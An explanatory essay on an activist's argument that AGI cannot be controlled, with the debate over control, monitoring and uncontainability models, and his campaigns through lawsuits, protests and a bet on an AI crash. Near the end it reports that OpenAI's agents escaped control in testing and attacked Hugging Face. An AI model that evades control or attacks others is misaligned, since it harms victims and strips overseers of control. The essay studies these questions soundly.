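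The conclusion is that the machinery's effects build up until nobody can survive them. Landry estimates this would take less than 500 years. The Stop AI press release put the chance that AGI causes human extinction above 99%, on the grounds that nobody can prove it won't eventually want something fatal to us. Ellen admitted this was "a reasoning leap", since a lack of proof that something is safe doesn't make it almost certainly deadly, but defended the number, writing that failures would keep occurring and, over a long enough period, would push the risk past 99%.

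That is true if the risk never falls much. A constant risk of about 0.9% a year adds up to 99% over 500 years. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the total never exceeds about 18%, however long the machinery lasts. Ellen therefore needs to show why AGI could not keep getting safer, and the only candidate is the claim that selection always outruns control.

### Could an aligned system prevent this?

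The most direct objection came from a commenter who expected a single aligned AI to end up in charge of the world. In the commenter's view, this AI would care about people and be clever enough to notice that selection among its own parts might kill people. It would therefore make sure that its deliberate decisions shaped the world, rather than whatever happened to replicate best. It could also design a successor whose error-correcting codes detected and repaired mistakes in stored data so well that almost no copy would ever become corrupted.

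Ellen answered that this assumes the AGI can do what the essay says it can't. Ellen thought the commenter was treating error correction as magic. Error-correcting codes can check whether a file matches the original, but a learning system has to change its files, and no code can tell whether a new version will have harmful effects in the world. Checking each component requires several other components, which have side effects of their own. The checks also take time, and the harm may spread before they finish.

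This argument has some merit. Perfect copying would preserve an AI's goals only if the goals were right to begin with and meant the same thing in new circumstances. But a system could copy its goals faithfully while learning new facts, and use those goals to judge what it learned. Ellen shows that this would be difficult, but not that it would fail.

Another commenter, Mitchell, asked Ellen whether the problem is logically unsolvable or just very hard in practice. Mitchell agreed that machines' physical needs create a real pressure but doubted that it must outweigh every other pressure. Mitchell argued that intelligent beings can resist incentives for a long time, since parents toilet-train children and most Hindus in India have refused to eat cows for centuries. Ellen replied that children and cows have much the same bodily needs as the people around them. Ellen added that almost all machines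 would have to show such restraint, because a small group that abandoned it could keep growing until it killed everyone.

Mitchell also suggested using many safeguards that would all have to fail at once. If three safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, and fail independently, all three fail together one time in a billion. Ellen answered that this works for aircraft software, where engineers know what they are guarding against, but not for machinery that keeps reconfiguring itself. This is a good answer, since a change that defeats one safeguard may defeat the others too, but it doesn't show that such a change must happen.

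A reader of this exchange told Ellen that the claim that evolution would win out over control seemed "more asserted than proven". Ellen replied by describing a "fundamental inequality", which the essay's defenders regard as its core. Ellen argues that evolution works on every physical effect the machinery has, while control works only on the effects the machinery can detect and correct. Ellen also says that as a system gains components, their possible interactions multiply faster than the system's ability to track them.

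Even if this is true, it is the wrong comparison. Controllers need to remove harmful variants faster than those variants multiply, which doesn't require following every effect. Suppose the number of copies of a harmful component grows by 10% each year, and inspectors then find and destroy 20% of them. The number of copies falls by 12% a year, even if the inspectors understand almost nothing else about the component.

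Ellen's best reply is that inspection favours whatever the inspectors can't see, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But a process that is going to kill everyone will eventually become visible, because people will start to get ill or the air will change. Ellen compares this to climate change, which people noticed long ago and haven't stopped. The comparison is worrying, but climate change is hard to stop because many people profit from causing it. An aligned AGI would by definition aim to stop the harm, though it might no longer have enough control over its own parts to do so.

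Ellen's account works better as a warning about a badly designed machine economy, in which many systems compete and nobody is in charge. A critic in the Stop AI discussion compared it with an argument by Dan Hendrycks, who also thinks natural selection may favour dangerous AIs. Hendrycks suggests countering this by giving AIs well-designed motivations, limiting what they can do, and creating institutions that reward cooperation. The critic thought 99% confidence was unreasonable when such remedies exist, and noted that failures in today's chip factories don't pile up until everyone dies, because people and machines correct them. Ellen replied that those factories depend on living workers, so the ones that harm too many people suffer in the market, whereas self-sufficient machinery would not. This difference is real, and probably a good reason never to let machines run the whole supply chain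 alone.

### The "crankery" dispute

Many alignment researchers never reached these details. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, read one of Landry's essays and wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". Ellen thought Christiano had focused on a statement of the conclusion, misunderstood it and then dismissed the whole project.

Thomas Kwa, another alignment researcher, brought up the remark in January 2024 during an argument about whether AI Safety Camp deserved funding. Kwa put the chance that Landry's work was crankery at 90% or more, but said that the work was hard to read and that Kwa hadn't read it for that reason. The figure is therefore an estimate of whether Landry's work is worth reading, and gives little evidence about which step of the argument fails. Kwa added that if alignment is impossible, it is probably for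 a totally different reason.

Ellen argued that if there were even a 5% chance that alignment research was doomed, finding out would be very valuable. That is a reasonable case for having somebody check Landry's argument, but checking it takes a lot of work. Landry's underlying philosophy fills a 517-page book, *An Immanent Metaphysics*, which uses words such as "proof" and "theorem" in unusual senses. Ellen at first thought some of Landry's spoken answers were like "a word salad", and spent a year and a half probing the argument before accepting it. A critic who later read about 50 pages of Landry's articles called them reasonably coherent but oddly worded and far too confident.

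Ellen objected to critics who relied on reputation, then pointed out that Landry had received $170,000 from a funder of AI safety work and had spent hours talking with Anders Sandberg, a well-known futurist. Neither these facts nor Christiano's remark shows whether the argument is sound. Ellen conceded one complaint, admitting that some early links to Landry's writing were not polished enough to share and had caused friction.

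Someone can support much of what Ellen does without accepting the claim that AGI can't be controlled. A former participant in AI Safety Camp, who donated €5,000 to keep it going, said that Ellen had posted "cranky technical stuff" during that edition but that the programme was still fantastic. Linda Linsefors, who ran the camp with Ellen, said they worked very well together. Linsefors thinks alignment is probably possible but isn't sure, and was still trying to understand why Ellen disagrees. Linsefors believes researchers need more time even if it is possible, and that efforts to stop or slow AI are therefore good as long as their side effects aren't too harmful. These reasons support a pause better than a permanent halt.

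*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, an outside summary that Ellen helped edit, takes no position on whether the argument is true. Its writer became less sceptical after understanding the argument better, and wanted people to engage with the reasoning when deciding whether to accept or reject it.

### Restatements and attempts at proof

In January 2025, in *What do you mean with 'alignment is solvable in principle'?*, Ellen defined alignment as, at a minimum, controlling AGI's components so that they very probably don't cause human extinction. This standard is modest, so the claim that nobody can meet it is a strong one. Between July and October, Ellen published four more posts on evolution and control, including *Evolution is dumb and slow, right?* Ellen had earlier argued that machines could evolve much faster than living things because they can copy code almost instantly, produce new hardware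 within months, and reuse abilities that people have already built.

The last of the four, *Designing for perpetual control*, prompted a discussion of whether machines might look after people without anyone controlling them. A commenter suggested that AIs uncertain of their own future might protect the rights of every individual, weak or strong, since any of them could one day be weak. The same rules could then protect humans. Ellen answered that machines would learn to meet their own needs first, and that people would be dead before the machines learned to meet human needs. In Ellen's view, people also couldn't work in exchange for support, because machines would outdo them at every kind of work. The commenter also observed that humanity is a learning system that has to control itself indefinitely. If incomplete control made extinction certain for any such system, halting AGI wouldn't save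 us, so the argument has to rest on how machines differ from people, mainly in their physical needs.

Landry and Sandberg have tried to formalize part of the claim mathematically. Their "hashiness" model is named after hash functions, which scramble data so that changing one character of the input changes the whole output. They use it to study how far AGI's effects on the world are similarly scrambled. If safe and deadly actions are thoroughly mixed together, a controller simpler than the AGI can't tell them apart in advance. *Formalize the hashiness model of AGI uncontainability*, a call for collaborators, says that explaining a model of uncontainability to Sandberg took eight hours of conversation. The project aimed to produce a mathematical proof, but none seems to have appeared.

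Even a proof might establish little about real AGI, because it would apply only if real AGI resembles a hash function, and engineers usually prefer designs whose behaviour they can predict. The model also covers only the claim that nobody could contain AGI, not the stronger claim that it would converge on killing everyone.

Other formal results have the same limitation. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who shares Ellen's conclusion, collected many of them in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), including work by the physicist David Wolpert that rules out an infallible, general-purpose control device. But people also lack infallible control over aircraft and power stations. Yampolskiy also allows for the weaker claim that controlling AGI may be possible but is difficult. *Why They Disagree* (2025) lays out a version of his case in which permanent safety would require writing the most complex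 software ever and keeping it free of bugs for a century or more. Meeting that standard would be hopeless, but it is necessary only if any bug could be fatal.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) says that a checker could certify a fixed snapshot of an AGI, but that no algorithm can extend that certificate to the system after it changes itself. Using a second AGI as the checker doesn't help, because that one would need checking too. If this is right, nobody can have the lasting guarantee that Ellen asks for, and anyone who thinks AGI should wait for one has a reason to oppose building it at all. But a system that nobody can certify may still be safe, and the result gives no reason to think that machinery would evolve towards killing us.

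## How does Ellen propose to restrict AI companies, and how has that gone?

In the 2022 list, Ellen argued that people could stop AGI development, but he didn't explain who should do it or how. He did so later, mostly in forum posts and calls for collaborators. He wants groups that already have complaints against AI companies to restrict four things the companies depend on: data, work, uses and hardware. Artists and privacy advocates would cut off free data, and workers and whistleblowers would resist shoddy automation. Consumer groups would oppose unsafe products, and environmentalists and rural residents would oppose data centres.

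Few of these people worry mainly about extinction, and they don't need to for the plan to work. Ellen prefers the plan to a global moratorium because each group can start now, before governments agree on anything. He told one supporter of a moratorium that relying on a treaty felt like "a Hail Mary". The supporter replied that passing laws could well be quicker than beating OpenAI in court.

Ellen has also noticed possible allies on the American right. In September 2025 he shared a report that MAGA speakers at a conservative conference were mostly against AI. LessWrong users gave it 152 points, more than they gave his attack on Anthropic that month.

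### Four ways to slow a model down

Companies train general-purpose models on text and images scraped from much of the internet. If they needed consent from every rights holder, they would have to give up much of that variety or spend years negotiating for it. A company building a narrow model, such as one that reads X-rays, would lose far less. Ellen accepts that licensed textbooks might be enough to train a fairly good chatbot, but doubts that it could handle the range of situations ChatGPT does. Requiring consent would probably restrict companies less now, because they also train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks and needs much less scraped text.

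Restrictions on work seem the weakest of the four. Ellen wants employment and whistleblowing laws to protect people whom AI companies underpay or mislead. A commenter objected that the companies pay their researchers well and can easily find more who don't fear extinction. Ellen answered that the companies also rely on many outsourced data workers, who earn little. Paying those workers properly would raise costs but wouldn't stop a company with billions to spend. A whistleblower might do more, by revealing documents that turn the public or a regulator against the company.

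In *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* (2024), Ellen suggested that companies should need approval before selling a model. They would have to design it for uses specified in advance, and independent auditors would check the safety tests. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, so a strict version of this rule would keep it off the market without anyone having to prove that AGI is deadly. But the rule would apply only to sales, so a company could still build a dangerous model for its own use.

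Ellen proposes using environmental law to restrict hardware. A commenter pointed out that an AI running on nuclear power is no less dangerous than one running on coal. Ellen agreed, but said that mining, chip production and data centres also pollute in other ways. Planning disputes can slow AI whatever the power source, because a data centre can't train models while it waits for a permit. Local opposition has grown independently of Ellen. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* cites a report of a "sharp escalation" in activism against data centres in the second quarter of 2025.

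### Suing over copyright

Ellen put the most work into copyright. He asked AI safety funders to fund lawsuits by artists and writers, and wanted to prepare a European case carefully rather than file it fast. The plaintiffs in an American case against the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion had called its outputs "mosaics", which Ellen considered a technical mistake. A commenter warned that losing a case can set a precedent that protects the companies, and Ellen called this a strong point.

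A few readers objected that copyright suits don't aim to prevent extinction. Another commenter compared the suits to one brought by local people against a coal power plant that would spoil their view. Environmentalists who want to stop the plant don't care about the view, and moving the plant would satisfy the locals but not them. The commenter argued that the environmentalists should still support the suit, because delays and legal costs might stop the project and the locals are doing most of the work. Ellen accepted this as a sufficient reason for people worried about extinction to contribute, though he also thinks that today's harms and extinction lie on the same path.

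The analogy works as long as the company can't buy off the locals. One critic thought that many artists would settle for royalties, which wouldn't reduce the danger. Ellen replied that artists want companies to ask for consent, and that most of those he talked to didn't want large generative models copying their work at all. But in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle a suit by authors over pirated books. That was about two months' revenue at the rate of $9 billion a year it had reached by the end of 2025. Anthropic carried on training models, and AI development hardly slowed.

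Lawsuits are also slow. The critic offered to contribute if any case was likely to finish within 6 to 12 months, but expected OpenAI to drag out appeals until it was too late. Courts can dismiss a case without deciding whether the company did anything wrong. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its for-profit restructuring. Stop AI, where Ellen was an organiser, also called the restructuring illegal. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors accepted OpenAI's argument that Musk had sued too late.

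Another worry was that nuisance suits would alienate sympathetic people inside the companies. Ellen counters that years of friendliness helped the companies grow, and that their leaders will promise caution but not practice it until somebody has leverage over them. He points to animal welfare groups, which negotiate with companies while increasing public pressure on them. His critic conceded that the old approach had relied too much on persuading insiders.

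### A camp with two reputations

Ellen runs the Stop/Pause area at AI Safety Camp. He accepts projects that could robustly help to pause or stop AI and that take other communities' concerns into account. Two mathematicians also worked with Anders Sandberg at the camp and tried to formalise the hashiness model.

His reputation has cost the camp money. When the camp was short of funds in early 2024, one commenter wrote that "stop AI" was a reasonable position, but that Ellen seemed to have "gone off the deep end". This was their main reason for not supporting the camp, and they might otherwise have filled the funding gap. They had also heard at least three or four conversations in which people hesitated to take part because of Ellen. Ellen asked for specifics, and the commenter replied that his arguments were incomprehensible and that he got upset when people tried to explain why.

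Linda Linsefors answered that Ellen had so far not accepted any project that Linsefors would have rejected. If so, the projects hadn't gotten worse, though the camp could still have lost good applicants. The camp survived and was raising money for its twelfth edition in March 2026.

### Blocking OpenAI's doors

Two activists founded Stop AI in 2024 after falling out with PauseAI, a larger group that campaigns for a temporary pause and forbids its volunteers from breaking the law. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI in the United States, says in Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) that she "kicked them out" because they wanted to use civil disobedience.

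Ellen joined Stop AI as an organiser and posted its press release for a sit-in at OpenAI's gate, planned for 21 October 2024. The protesters meant to block the gate, get arrested, and return until the authorities kept them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. If the defence succeeded, they hoped to be free to keep blocking the gate. The group promised to stay peaceful, and Ellen wrote that it refused to work with any activist who did not plan to do the same.

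According to the press release, a small group could "very easily" stop AGI development by repeatedly blocking offices and data centres. In his own notes, Ellen expected the sit-in only to be a "thorn in OpenAI's side", and thought that stopping AI would take many communities. He also corrected his colleague's statistics, because the release's 14–30% chance of extinction combined the results of two different surveys into one range.

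A commenter on the EA Forum told Ellen that the release was badly written and would hurt the cause. The commenter expected readers to see a risk above 99% in bold red type, find that hardly any experts agreed, and dismiss the group as cranks. Someone else doubted that the public checks whether experts agree, since Extinction Rebellion became well known while going further than climate scientists do. Ellen broadly accepted the criticism of the writing.

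The case that reached a jury came from a later protest, on 22 February 2025, when Stop AI members chained and locked the front door of an OpenAI office and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public pavement, but they refused. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, became the first of them to stand trial in San Francisco. Kaufmyn's lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Sam Altman, but the court threw out the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

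In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. The SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* called the verdict a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety. The sentence was two weeks in jail. Stop AI did not win the legal freedom it had hoped for, but it got publicity. Only Gazetteer SF had answered the group's emailed invitation to a press conference before the trial, but Democracy Now! later broadcast an interview with Kaufmyn from jail, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*. In it Kaufmyn complained about surveillance, lost jobs and suicides as well as extinction, much as Ellen's coalition would.

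In November 2025 one of Stop AI's founders allegedly punched the group's leader, who had refused him access to its money, and told him that "the nonviolence ship has sailed for me". Stop AI expelled the founder and warned the police and AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. Ellen, by then an adviser to the group, wrote that he felt responsible for not having seen that this could happen. Commenters praised how the group had handled it. Stop AI enforced its nonviolence rule promptly, but the rule couldn't ensure that everyone who believed the world was about to end would follow it.

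### The attack on Anthropic

Ellen's best-known attack on a company was aimed at Anthropic, the one many alignment researchers trusted most. In *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, posted in September 2025, he argued that Anthropic's founders had sped up the race they said they feared. They had helped scale up the GPT models at OpenAI, then left to found a company that competed to build stronger ones. He also accused Anthropic of lobbying for rules that kept its accountability low.

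In the best reply in the forum discussions, a critic asked how Anthropic slowing down would lead to a global stop. The critic argued that if one company held back, the others would take its customers, so activists should press governments instead and judge each company by whether it lobbies for or against regulation. The critic added that the world spent over $600 billion a year on AI and less than $0.2 billion on AI safety, so doubling the safety work would cost about 0.03% of the industry's spending, while cutting that spending by even a few per cent would be hard.

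The spending figures are a better defense of alignment researchers in general than of Anthropic's founders, who also worked on making models more powerful. The point about lobbying is stronger. In 2025 the critic was disappointed that Anthropic wasn't pressing the government urgently, but Amodei's 2026 proposals for pacing AI would come closer to what the critic wanted. The proposals don't show that founding Anthropic was a good idea, since a company that helped create a race may still be useful in slowing it.

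### Waiting for a crash

Since 2024 Ellen has put much of his hope in a collapse of AI investment. He expects that it would distract executives, reduce their political influence, and turn the media against them. For a short time the coalition could then get existing laws enforced and new ones passed, including limits on computing power. *Preparing for an AI Market Crash* (2025), a sequence of three posts, argues that the movement isn't ready for a crash and discusses how to fund the preparation.

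Ellen concedes that after a crash the public would doubt that AGI was possible, making rules aimed at AGI itself harder to pass, but he thinks other restrictions would be enough. A crash also might not last. Ellen notes that companies such as Google came to dominate the American economy after the dot-com bubble burst, and he expects that within twenty years AI could automate major sectors of physical work. The restrictions would have to stay in force long after investors came back.

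He forecast a large fall in AI investment and a crash in AI companies' shares by August 2029, both lasting at least three months. He revised these forecasts repeatedly in the comments on Remmelt's post about the bubble.

| Date | Chance of a crash | Ellen's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2024 | 80% or more | Huge spending, little revenue |
| 10 October 2024 | 90% or more | None given |
| 11 November 2024 | 80% | The incoming Trump administration's ties to tech investors |
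| 12 February 2025 | 40% | Tech leaders' rapid influence on that administration |
| 27 February 2025 | 50% | Microsoft cancelled data centre deals; AI companies were losing money |
| 8 March 2025 | 60% | OpenAI's disappointing new model; a possible recession |
| 17 March 2025 | 70% | Two hours spent weighing the factors |

Publishing every revision was honest, but the estimates moved too much. Raising the probability of a crash from 40% to 70% in 33 days multiplies the odds by 3.5, and a few cancelled contracts and one weak model don't seem like enough evidence for that. Ellen admitted that the fall to 40% had been an overreaction.

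In May 2025 Ellen bet on a crash with Marcus Abramovitch, an experienced trader and forecaster. Under the terms in *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* (2025), Ellen would pay $5,000 if there was no crash by the end of 2026, and Abramovitch would pay $25,000 if there was. A crash meant that at least two of these three things happened:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $1.6 billion.
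- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 was below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data centre revenue was below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

Ellen stood to win $25,000 if there was a crash and lose $5,000 if there wasn't, so he would break even on average if the chance of a crash was one in six. He put the chance at about a quarter, which made the bet worth an average of $2,500 to him. Abramovitch put it at about 4%, which made his side worth an average of $3,800. Ellen's estimate doesn't contradict his forecast of 70%, because the bet ended more than two and a half years earlier and depended on revenue. Ellen had wanted to measure investment, but Abramovitch worried that interest rates or tariffs could affect it.

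Ellen later lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to one in eight, which gave the bet an expected loss of $1,250. It could still have made sense as a hedge, since he planned to give any winnings to someone organising communities against the weakened companies. At those odds, the bet was worth making if a dollar after a crash would do at least 1.4 times as much good as a dollar without one.

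Ellen lost the bet long before its deadline. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, eight times its threshold, and by early 2026 both it and Anthropic had taken in enough to clear their thresholds for that year too. Two of the three conditions could no longer be met, whatever happened to Nvidia. Abramovitch asked for payment and offered to make another, similar bet.

### Lawsuits and polls in 2026

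Ellen's forecast runs until August 2029 and could still come true, but the slump he was counting on had not arrived by late 2026. Law360 reports that investors valued OpenAI at around $852 billion by mid-2026. The economist Torsten Slok calculated that AI accounted for 87% of venture capital funding and nearly half of new investment-grade corporate bonds. With that much money at stake, a crash would do more damage than one in 2024 would have, and politicians would have a stronger reason to rescue the industry.

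The public turned against the companies without a crash. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In 2024, when Stop AI cited a poll in a press release showing that 63% wanted regulators to prevent superintelligent AI, Ellen gave a good reason for caution about such numbers. He wrote that clicking an answer takes little commitment, and that he expected that most Americans did not feel strongly yet.

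On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models. They object to an industry treating its own unsafe products "as inevitable" (quoted in Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Ellen made a similar complaint in 2022, though neither he nor AI Safety Camp is a plaintiff.

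The suit uses California's unfair competition law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) says the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including developing AGI and having AI systems improve themselves. Ellen had expected outside groups to sue over their own grievances and slow AGI as a side effect. These groups sued over AGI itself, which suggests that he underestimated how much they would worry about catastrophe themselves. But their claim is harder to win than a copyright claim, because a judge would have to find that building AGI is already illegal even though Congress has never regulated it. No court has ruled yet. Even a complete victory would leave developers outside the suit, including those in China, free to continue.

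California's own suit against OpenAI relies on things that have already gone wrong. The state says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). One of Ellen's critics had argued that laws that punish harm afterwards are a poor fit for AI that becomes dangerous suddenly, especially during development. California has shown that a state can at least sue over what happens in testing. But it sued four months after the attack, which is soon enough only if people survive the first serious accident.
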